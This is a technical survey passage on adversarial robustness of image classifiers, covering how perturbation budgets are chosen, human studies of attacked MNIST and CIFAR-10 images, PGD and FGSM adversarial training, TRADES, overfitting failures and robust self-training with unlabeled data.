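Yang and colleagues measured this in four datasets. They found the smallest l-infinity distance between two training images with different labels, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class. The last column below shows the first distance divided by twice the usual budget. A value above 1 means that perturbations within that budget cannot turn two training images from different classes into the same image.

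| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training image of different classes | Twice the usual budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.600 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.031 | 5.7 |

The SVHN figure excludes three faulty examples out of 73,257, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, has a few similar cases.

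Yang and colleagues used these distances to argue against the view that a robust classifier must lose clean accuracy. Suppose that images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image x by less than r, the altered image is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, because x was at least 2r from those classes. The classifier therefore labels x and every such altered image correctly, so it is perfectly accurate on clean images and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r.

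The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image in each class. A real classifier has only a training set, and a new image of a cat may be closer to some training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), a follow-up, calls this a misalignment problem and points out that classes can be well separated while some images still lie far from the rest of their own class.

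These distances are also a poor measure of how similar the pictures look, since even a slightly rotated copy of a picture can be much further from the original. A distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 means only that at least one pixel value differs by 54 brightness steps. The measurement rules out little besides near-duplicates with different labels.

The main limitation of this measurement for choosing a budget is that it covers only images in the dataset. The condition on ε concerns every image in S(x), almost none of which are in any dataset. An attacker may be able to turn a 3 into something that people read as a 5 even if no 5 in the dataset is close to that 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result for actual images may not hold for all the images each class could contain. Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in MNIST images within a budget of 0.3, even though the closest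 digits of different classes in the dataset are 0.737 apart.

### When the true class changes and the model keeps its answer

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the correct answer but not the model's.

Their program made such images automatically. It took an MNIST test digit and searched the other classes for the closest digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original with that digit as a guide, always using the full l-infinity budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

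Forty people then labeled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

| Budget | Method | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
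| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At the standard MNIST budget, roughly one digit in four or five can become a different digit. This is a lower bound, since a better method might find more.

The team next measured how often models' predictions matched people's new labels on the automatically altered digits that had changed class. At 0.3, a network with ordinary training matched 33% of the labels, while the network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained at the same budget matched 0%. These percentages come from only about 20 digits, so the exact values mean little, but the ordinary network also did better at 0.4 (51% against 16%), although that is a larger budget than the robust network was trained for.

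A standard robustness test scores these cases the wrong way round. It counts the adversarially trained network as correct for keeping the original label, and the ordinary network as wrong whenever its prediction changes to match the new digit.

A proof of robustness does not help if the budget is too large. Another group had built an MNIST classifier with a proof that it gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits under every change up to 0.4. On all 100 digits altered automatically at that budget, the classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original labels, many of which no longer apply to the altered digits.

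Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this. MNIST digits are centered and tidied up, so a classifier can do well with features that have little to do with the shape of digits in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels, which helps identify 8s in MNIST and still works when pixels are changed by 0.4. When they also rotated and shifted the training images slightly, models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than a model with no defense.

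The problem also occurs at budgets that aren't clearly too large. When the team trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, each increase made the networks more robust in the usual sense but less likely to change their prediction when the true class changed. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 failed to do so more often than an undefended network.

MNIST is unusual because its standard budget is almost ten times CIFAR-10's. For photographs, the examples that Tramèr and colleagues collect from other work use budgets well above the usual ones. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another, yet some defenses have aimed for robustness at that budget. The changes that misled people in Sharif's experiment were about 25/255.

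### How people did on attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on CIFAR-10 images perturbed within the usual budget of 8/255. They first trained a network that set a record, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images, then the unaltered versions, each time rating their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

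The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The 64% follows from their average accuracy over the full test set, which would be 90.46% if they were right about all the other 7,371 images.

The researchers then classed an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had drawn recognizable features of another animal into the picture. The rest were too unclear to show any particular object.

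Changes of 8 brightness steps are enough for this because CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels and the attack chose the changes by following the gradients of a very robust network. To fool such a network, an attack usually has to change features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more easily than those made by attacking ordinary ones.

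By this count, about 28% of the errors that AutoAttack found in the record-setting network were on images that no longer belonged to their original class. The researchers propose removing such images from the test. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

The study implies a ceiling of about 90% for robust accuracy at 8/255, and the paper's scaling laws, which predict accuracy from the amount of computation and data, also level off near 90%. There are several reasons to treat the number as rough:

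- Only three people took part, and all of them belonged to the research team.
- Nobody checked whether they would get the other 7,371 attacked images right.
- The network misclassified about 630 test images before any attack, so some of the 2,629 may have been hard to recognize from the start.
- The attack targeted the network. As the paper notes, the result says nothing about how people would do against changes designed to fool them.
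- Average human error and the share of invalid images are different quantities. Only 7.3% of the test images were invalid, which would put the ceiling nearer 93%.

The 90% figure is not a mathematical limit either. Yang and colleagues cite calculations showing that a classifier could achieve zero robust error on standard datasets at typical budgets. This is compatible with the human estimate, because a classifier could in principle score 100% at 8/255 by keeping the label "horse" for a picture that now looks like a dog to everyone, just as the MNIST networks kept the label "3" for a 5. If the human estimate is about right, a model that scores well above 90% has probably learned to ignore changes that matter. Today's best models still score far enough below 90% that most of their measured errors are real.

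Invalid images can also get into training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker attack used in adversarial training turned into something between a horse and a dog, though its training label is still "horse". They didn't measure how common such images are or how much they affect the trained model.

### Reporting and justifying a budget

Since no single ε is right for every image, reporting robust accuracy at several budgets is more informative than reporting it at one. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero, never rises as ε grows, and must have fallen to the accuracy of always giving the same answer by the time ε is 0.5. How quickly it falls in between varies a lot. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the training budget of 0.3, which a single result at 0.3 would not show. One of the SVHN networks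 from Carmon and colleagues had a guaranteed accuracy of 93.2% with no perturbation, 84.5% at 1/255, 69.7% at 2/255 and 59.5% at 0.01 (about 2.5/255). These are proven lower bounds, so the true curve may fall more slowly.

The attack has to be tuned for each budget, or the curve of accuracy against budget will partly reflect how well the attack's settings suited each one. When Carmon and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 models over a range of budgets, they tuned the attack separately for each model and budget. Their model, trained with unlabeled images, had higher accuracy under attack at every budget tested. It also helps to state the training budget, because testing one model at several budgets measures something different from training a new model for each.

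The conventional budgets are no guide for a new kind of image. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, use a budget of 0.1 for classifying chest X-rays as COVID-positive or negative and give no reason when they introduce it. That budget allows changes of 25 brightness steps, which might be enough to add or hide the faint shading that a doctor looks for.

A better approach is to alter images by the full budget and ask people who know the subject whether the correct label has changed. Some images should be altered by hand, as in the MNIST study, and others by attacking a robust model, as in the CIFAR-10 study, because random noise alone rarely forms a meaningful pattern. The budget is too large if people's labels change often, and a larger one may be worth testing too if they never change.

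A larger training budget usually lowers clean accuracy. Kang's group found that clean accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower with a budget of 32/255 than with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to current training methods, because the classes in the standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They found that adversarially trained networks did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap. At 32/255, though, some of the loss may come from the budget itself, because the network has to learn the original labels for images that now show something else.

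## Training a classifier against the budget

A norm and a budget define S(x), the set of allowed versions of an image x. Adversarial training tries to make the model right on all of them, for every training image. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss on any allowed version of it. In the notation used here, the goal that Mądry and colleagues set is

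min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

where E_(x,y) is the average over pairs of an image and its label. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximization, which amounts to attacking the network as it currently stands. The minimum outside it is training. If the highest loss for an image is below about 0.69, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half on every allowed version, so no allowed change can fool it. However, this holds only for the images in the average, and only if the search really found the highest loss.

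### One training step

Nobody can solve either part exactly for a neural network of useful size, so training programs alternate between the two. One step goes as follows:

1. Take a minibatch, a small random group of training images (often 128).
2. Keep the weights fixed, and search S(x) for a version x′ of each image with a high loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

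The program then discards the altered images. By the next epoch, or pass through the training set, the weights have changed, so the program has to search again for ways to alter the same images.

Step 3 treats x′ as fixed, although the worst version of an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximizer is exact, because the gradient there gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Adversarial training of neural networks meets neither condition, because common network layers have kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

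### FGSM and PGD

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from Goodfellow's group that moves each pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then clips the result to valid pixel values. If the gradient were the same everywhere in S(x), this would solve the inner maximization exactly. But a neural network's loss curves, so FGSM can miss the worst change.

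Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. In the pseudocode below, clip(v, a, b) replaces any value in v that is below a with a, and any value above b with b.

```
input: image x, label y, weights θ, budget ε, step size α, number of steps K

x′ ← x + random noise, uniform between −ε and +ε for each pixel value
x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)
repeat K times:
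    g  ← gradient of L(θ, x′, y) with respect to x′
    x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)          # sign step
    x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)    # back to the budget
    x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)            # back to valid pixels
return x′
```

The sign step moves every pixel value by α, however small its gradient is. With a random start, the search begins in a different part of S(x) each time. Mądry and colleagues use only one start per image and epoch, since each epoch draws a new one.

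The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is 10 steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031. Each pixel value may lie anywhere in a range of width 0.062, and 10 steps cover 0.07, so a value that starts at one end can reach the other. Mądry's group used 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. These steps cover 14/255, but the range is 16/255 wide, so a value that starts less than 2/255 from one end cannot reach the other.

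Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart in S(x) but had very similar losses. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledge that their runs can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

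The number of attack steps also affects the accuracy that developers measure during training. The CIFAR-10 network from the same paper had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step attack used to train it, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Accuracy under the training attack therefore probably overestimates robust accuracy.

### What the training costs

Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs another pair, as in ordinary training. Training with K steps therefore requires about K + 1 times as much computation per epoch, or 11 times as much with 10 steps.

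Measured times are close to the expected ratio of 8 : 2 : 1. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed three methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and hardware. An epoch took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD, 25 seconds with FGSM and 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to update both the image and the weights.

The number of epochs matters as much as the time each one takes. The original training program from Mądry's group took about 83 hours on this hardware. Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD in 17 minutes with 7-step PGD training and in 6 minutes with FGSM. They used a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs from 205 to 10 for PGD and 15 for FGSM. These changes account for most of the speed-up,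 since replacing PGD with FGSM reduced training time by less than a factor of three.

### TRADES: a penalty for changing the prediction

Training on the worst images alone gives developers no direct control over how much clean accuracy they lose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

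The natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary to another class. Their method, TRADES, has a term in the loss for each part:

L_TRADES(θ, x, y) = L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such lists differ:

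KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero if the lists are the same and positive otherwise. Zhang's paper writes 1/λ for β and allows either order of the two lists. Carmon and colleagues note that the published code uses the order shown here.

Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% on the altered one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, a common choice, the loss is 0.11 + 6 × 0.23, or about 1.5. The penalty measures only how much the prediction changes, so it would be zero for a model that gave the correct class 1% on every allowed version of the image. That model's error would show up only in the first term, which would be 4.6.

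TRADES also searches with PGD, but maximizes the divergence instead of the loss. At x′ = x the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and a sign step would not change x′. The program therefore starts the search from x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

The penalty needs no label because it compares two predictions by the same model. Ordinary PGD training uses the label y in both the search and the weight update, whereas TRADES uses it only in the first term of its loss. Zhang and colleagues point out that extra unlabeled images can therefore be used to estimate the penalty better. Carmon's group explains that robustness requires stable predictions around natural images, and stability can be checked without knowing the correct label.

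The first term is still necessary because a model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same answer. Robust self-training, the semi-supervised method from Carmon's group, supplies pseudo-labels for that term.

### The price in clean accuracy

Raising β puts more weight on stability and less on getting unaltered images right. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard network of moderate size, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and tested it with 20-step PGD:

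| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β grows, further increases gain less accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 gains 15 points under attack and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 3 to 5 gains 1 point and loses 2. On a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 increased the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% and reduced the measured boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

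Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case where the conflict between natural accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate from one stripe to the next. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0%, but an attacker can always move a point into a neighboring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

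The classes in this example touch each other, but Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in the standard image datasets and found that those classes don't. The example therefore shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Part of the loss comes from the size of the network. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side must be more complicated than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training. The failure is easy to spot because clean accuracy falls to that of a constant guess. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images.

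### Catastrophic overfitting with one-step training

FGSM takes little compute, but training with it can fail abruptly. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, a fairly robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD, even on its own training images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tracked only FGSM accuracy would think the model had become more robust.

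In the same experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its allowed set. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear, and 0 means they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the original image no longer indicated how to raise the loss elsewhere in S(x), so FGSM produced harmless images and the network trained on those.

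The collapse doesn't require a deep network. They also saw it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, though, they couldn't trace the failure to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues found that a random start usually prevented the collapse in their short training runs, provided the step wasn't too large. Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, were:

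| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 | 8 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

One proposed explanation is that random starts help by making the training images more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so a network might learn to resist only such changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD and forcing every change to exactly +ε or −ε at the end of each attack. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD training, so the lack of in-between values can't be the main problem with plain FGSM.

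Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shrinks the average change to about the length of a 7/255 change in every pixel value, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. In support of this, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, when they stopped both runs early.

Random starts only postpone the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a network can recover if training switches to PGD for a few minibatches when the collapse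 happens.

Another remedy is GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to keep the gradients pointing the same way. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. That is roughly as slow as training with 5-step PGD, so GradAlign gives up much of the time that FGSM saves.

The failure is easy to detect but harder to explain. Wong and colleagues run a 5-step PGD attack on one minibatch of training images after each epoch and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes, including better starting points and not clipping the perturbation to the budget, and concludes that they don't adequately explain the mechanism.

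### Robust overfitting

Training with many PGD steps can also reduce robustness, but more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment from Mądry's group and tested the network throughout training. Accuracy on test images under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Test accuracy rarely drops like this in ordinary training, so developers usually train for as long as they can.

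The same decline, which they call robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 and has 100 classes. The ImageNet figure varied a lot over the last epochs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

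Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need different checks. A developer can detect catastrophic overfitting by comparing two attacks on the same images, because accuracy stays high under FGSM and collapses under PGD. To detect robust overfitting, a developer can run the same attack on training images and held-out images and see whether the gap in accuracy widens as training continues. GradAlign, which prevents catastrophic overfitting, didn't stop a slight decline in test accuracy when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for longer.

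Early stopping was the best simple remedy Rice and colleagues found. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the saved version of the network that did best. Its accuracy under attack on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version they would have chosen using the test images. Penalties on large weights left the final accuracy at 45% to 47%. Masking out a square in training images or blending pairs of them left it at about 51%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 added pseudo-labeled images did clearly better than early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

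Early stopping also changed the comparison between methods. TRADES had reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for the PGD-trained network from Mądry's group, but the TRADES network was saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy under attack fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack that Zhang's group had used. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES was therefore due to stopping early, although the best figures for both methods benefit from choosing the network on the test set.

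### Training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PGD training and TRADES as the standard comparisons. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorts newer methods by whether they train a single network, copy robustness from a large robust teacher network to a smaller one, or train a helper network alongside the main one. In AdaGAT's own method, which is of the third kind, the helper learns from unaltered images, and the main network learns to match the helper's outputs when given attacked versions of those images. An extra term in the helper's loss keeps its outputs close to those of the main network.

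The team compared methods on CIFAR-10 with a large network of a standard design. GAIRAT, one of the comparisons, gives some training images more weight than others:

| Training | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 55.1 | 51.7 |
| TRADES | 56.1 | 53.4 |
| GAIRAT | 59.5 | 40.3 |
| AdaGAT | 57.1 | 53.9 |

Under AutoAttack, AdaGAT is 2.2 points more accurate than PGD training but only half a point more accurate than TRADES, which is six years older. GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD and by far the lowest under AutoAttack, so an improvement against the attack used in training can disappear under a stronger attack.

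More training images have helped more than new losses. Carmon's group kept the TRADES loss, added 500,000 pseudo-labeled images, and reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adversarially trains CIFAR-10 classifiers on up to 50 million images generated by diffusion models. It also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, which improves both clean and robust accuracy. For ImageNet, it adversarially trains large networks pretrained on unlabeled images.

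The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy remains a concern. The 2026 paper notes that some methods designed to prevent robust overfitting reportedly lose clean accuracy when combined with generated images.

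## Adding unlabeled and generated images to the training

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it withstood nearly every attack on its training images. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

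A larger training set is the usual remedy for such a gap, but labeling images takes a lot of human work. Semi-supervised adversarial training avoids this work by adding unlabeled images. Researchers first collected these images from the web and later began generating them.

### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied the gap in a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The list x equals yμ, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each position. Each number in x is only weakly correlated with the label, so a classifier has to combine many of them.

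Carmon and colleagues give exact error rates for a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of θ·x. Such a classifier withstands every change up to ε if y(θ·x) is greater than ε‖θ‖₁. In this problem, y(θ·x) has a normal distribution with mean μ·θ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖₂, so

standard error = Q( μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

robust error = Q( (μ·θ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Q(0) is 50%, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(3) is about 0.1%.

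A simple way to learn θ is to average yᵢxᵢ over n labeled examples, which gives μ plus noise that shrinks as n grows. When the classifier sums d terms for an unaltered example, the errors from this noise mostly cancel. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker gains ε|θᵢ| from every weight, including those that are mostly noise. The learner therefore needs more examples to reduce the noise.

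Carmon's group set the squared length of μ to d and σ² to √(n₀d). With these settings, n₀ labeled examples are enough for a standard error of at most one third. For a robust error of at most 0.1%, either of these is enough:

- n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) labeled examples
- n₀ labeled examples and n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabeled ones

In the second case, the learner computes an initial θ from the labeled examples, uses it to label the unlabeled ones, and then averages again over the pseudo-labeled examples.

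If d/n₀ is one million and ε is 0.1, then ε²√(d/n₀) is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the formulas give 40·n₀ labeled examples, or n₀ labeled and 2,880·n₀ unlabeled ones. The guarantees don't strictly cover this case, because they hold only if ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a constant that the theorems don't specify, and the last step of the proof requires a value of at least about 56.

The closed form gives a rough check. After averaging n labeled examples, the ratio μ·θ/(σ‖θ‖₂) is close to 1/√(n₀/n + √(n₀/d)). With n = n₀ the ratio is about 1, so the standard error is about 16%. The attack subtracts up to 3.2 from the ratio, and typically about 2.5, so the robust error is about 94%. With 40·n₀ labeled examples the ratio rises to 6.2, and the robust error is at most about 0.12%.

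The same approximation suggests that 2,880·n₀ unlabeled examples are far more than necessary. If 84% of the pseudo-labels are right, the 16% that are wrong cancel part of the signal and leave 68% of it. Each pseudo-labeled example is then worth 0.68², or nearly half, of a labeled one, so about 86·n₀ of them would replace the 40·n₀ labeled examples. The factor of 288 is so large because the proof allows for pseudo-labels that are right only 58% of the time.

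Schmidt and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. With n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 log d) labeled examples or fewer, the expected robust error is at least about 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. When d/n₀ is one million and ε = 0.1, this number is below n₀, so the result doesn't show that robust learning needs more than n₀ labeled examples. It shows such a gap only when d/n₀ is much larger, and the gap then grows as d/n₀ increases.

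The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second problem from the same paper, every entry of x is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and can then learn from a single example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust on MNIST, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

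The saving in labels extends beyond Gaussian noise. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) allows any data distribution and any set of permitted changes. If some classifier in the chosen family makes no robust errors, the paper's learner needs about as many unlabeled examples as a supervised learner needs labeled ones, and sometimes only a handful of labels. If even the best classifier in the family has some robust error η, the guarantee is much weaker. With few labels, the method guarantees only that the error is at most slightly above 3η. For an η of 20%, that limit is about 60%, which is too high to be much use in practice. Getting close to η takes at least as many labels as the known minimum for supervised learning.

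### Robust self-training step by step

Carmon and colleagues turned the two-stage procedure into a method for neural networks, robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, without attacks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Run this classifier on every unlabeled image and store its answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets of images.

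The third step uses the TRADES loss and minimizes

Σᵢ L_TRADES(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + w · Σⱼ L_TRADES(θ, x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the labeled images, the second over the unlabeled images x̃ⱼ with their pseudo-labels ỹⱼ, and w sets the weight of the second. On CIFAR-10, half of each minibatch came from the 50,000 labeled images and half from 500,000 unlabeled ones, which amounts to w = 0.1. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

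The first classifier isn't robust, but it doesn't need to be, because it labels only unaltered images. Ordinary training already produces classifiers that are accurate on such images, so most pseudo-labels are correct even though robust accuracy is still low.

Uesato and colleagues call their version unsupervised adversarial training. One variant trains on fixed pseudo-labels, as above, but with the PGD training loss. Another uses no pseudo-labels and trains the network to give an attacked image the same prediction it currently gives the unaltered one. Their best method, UAT++, combines the two.

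The threat model enters in the third step. With the PGD loss, the term for an unlabeled image is

max_{x′ ∈ S(x̃)} L(θ, x′, ỹ)

which treats ỹ as the correct answer for every image in S(x̃). This assumes that the pseudo-label is right for x̃ and that no allowed change turns x̃ into a picture of something else. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the network learns the wrong answer for the whole set. TRADES uses the pseudo-label only for x̃ itself, but its penalty then pulls the predictions for the rest of the set toward the same answer.

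The second assumption is less certain for unlabeled images than for CIFAR-10's own. People chose the CIFAR-10 images as clear examples of their classes, but a picture from the web may already be ambiguous, and a small change could be enough to change its class.

### What the extra images gained

These are the main CIFAR-10 results from Carmon and colleagues at 8/255, under a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts that they tuned against their own model:

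| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, retrained with early stopping | 84.5 | 54.1 |
| TRADES plus stability penalty on 500,000 unlabeled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with the same 500,000 images | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because its network has the same design as the self-trained one, while the published TRADES network is slightly larger. Compared with that row, the extra images raised accuracy by 8.4 points under attack and by about 5 points on clean images.

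In the third row, the network trains on the unlabeled images without pseudo-labels, and most of the gain disappears. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed, mostly accurate pseudo-labels give the network a more direct signal than its own changing predictions.

Altering the labeled images more strongly didn't substitute for adding new images. In a network trained without early stopping, masking out a square in each image raised accuracy under attack from 47.5% to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, a learned set of image alterations, left it almost unchanged at 47.4%. Both methods help a lot in ordinary training.

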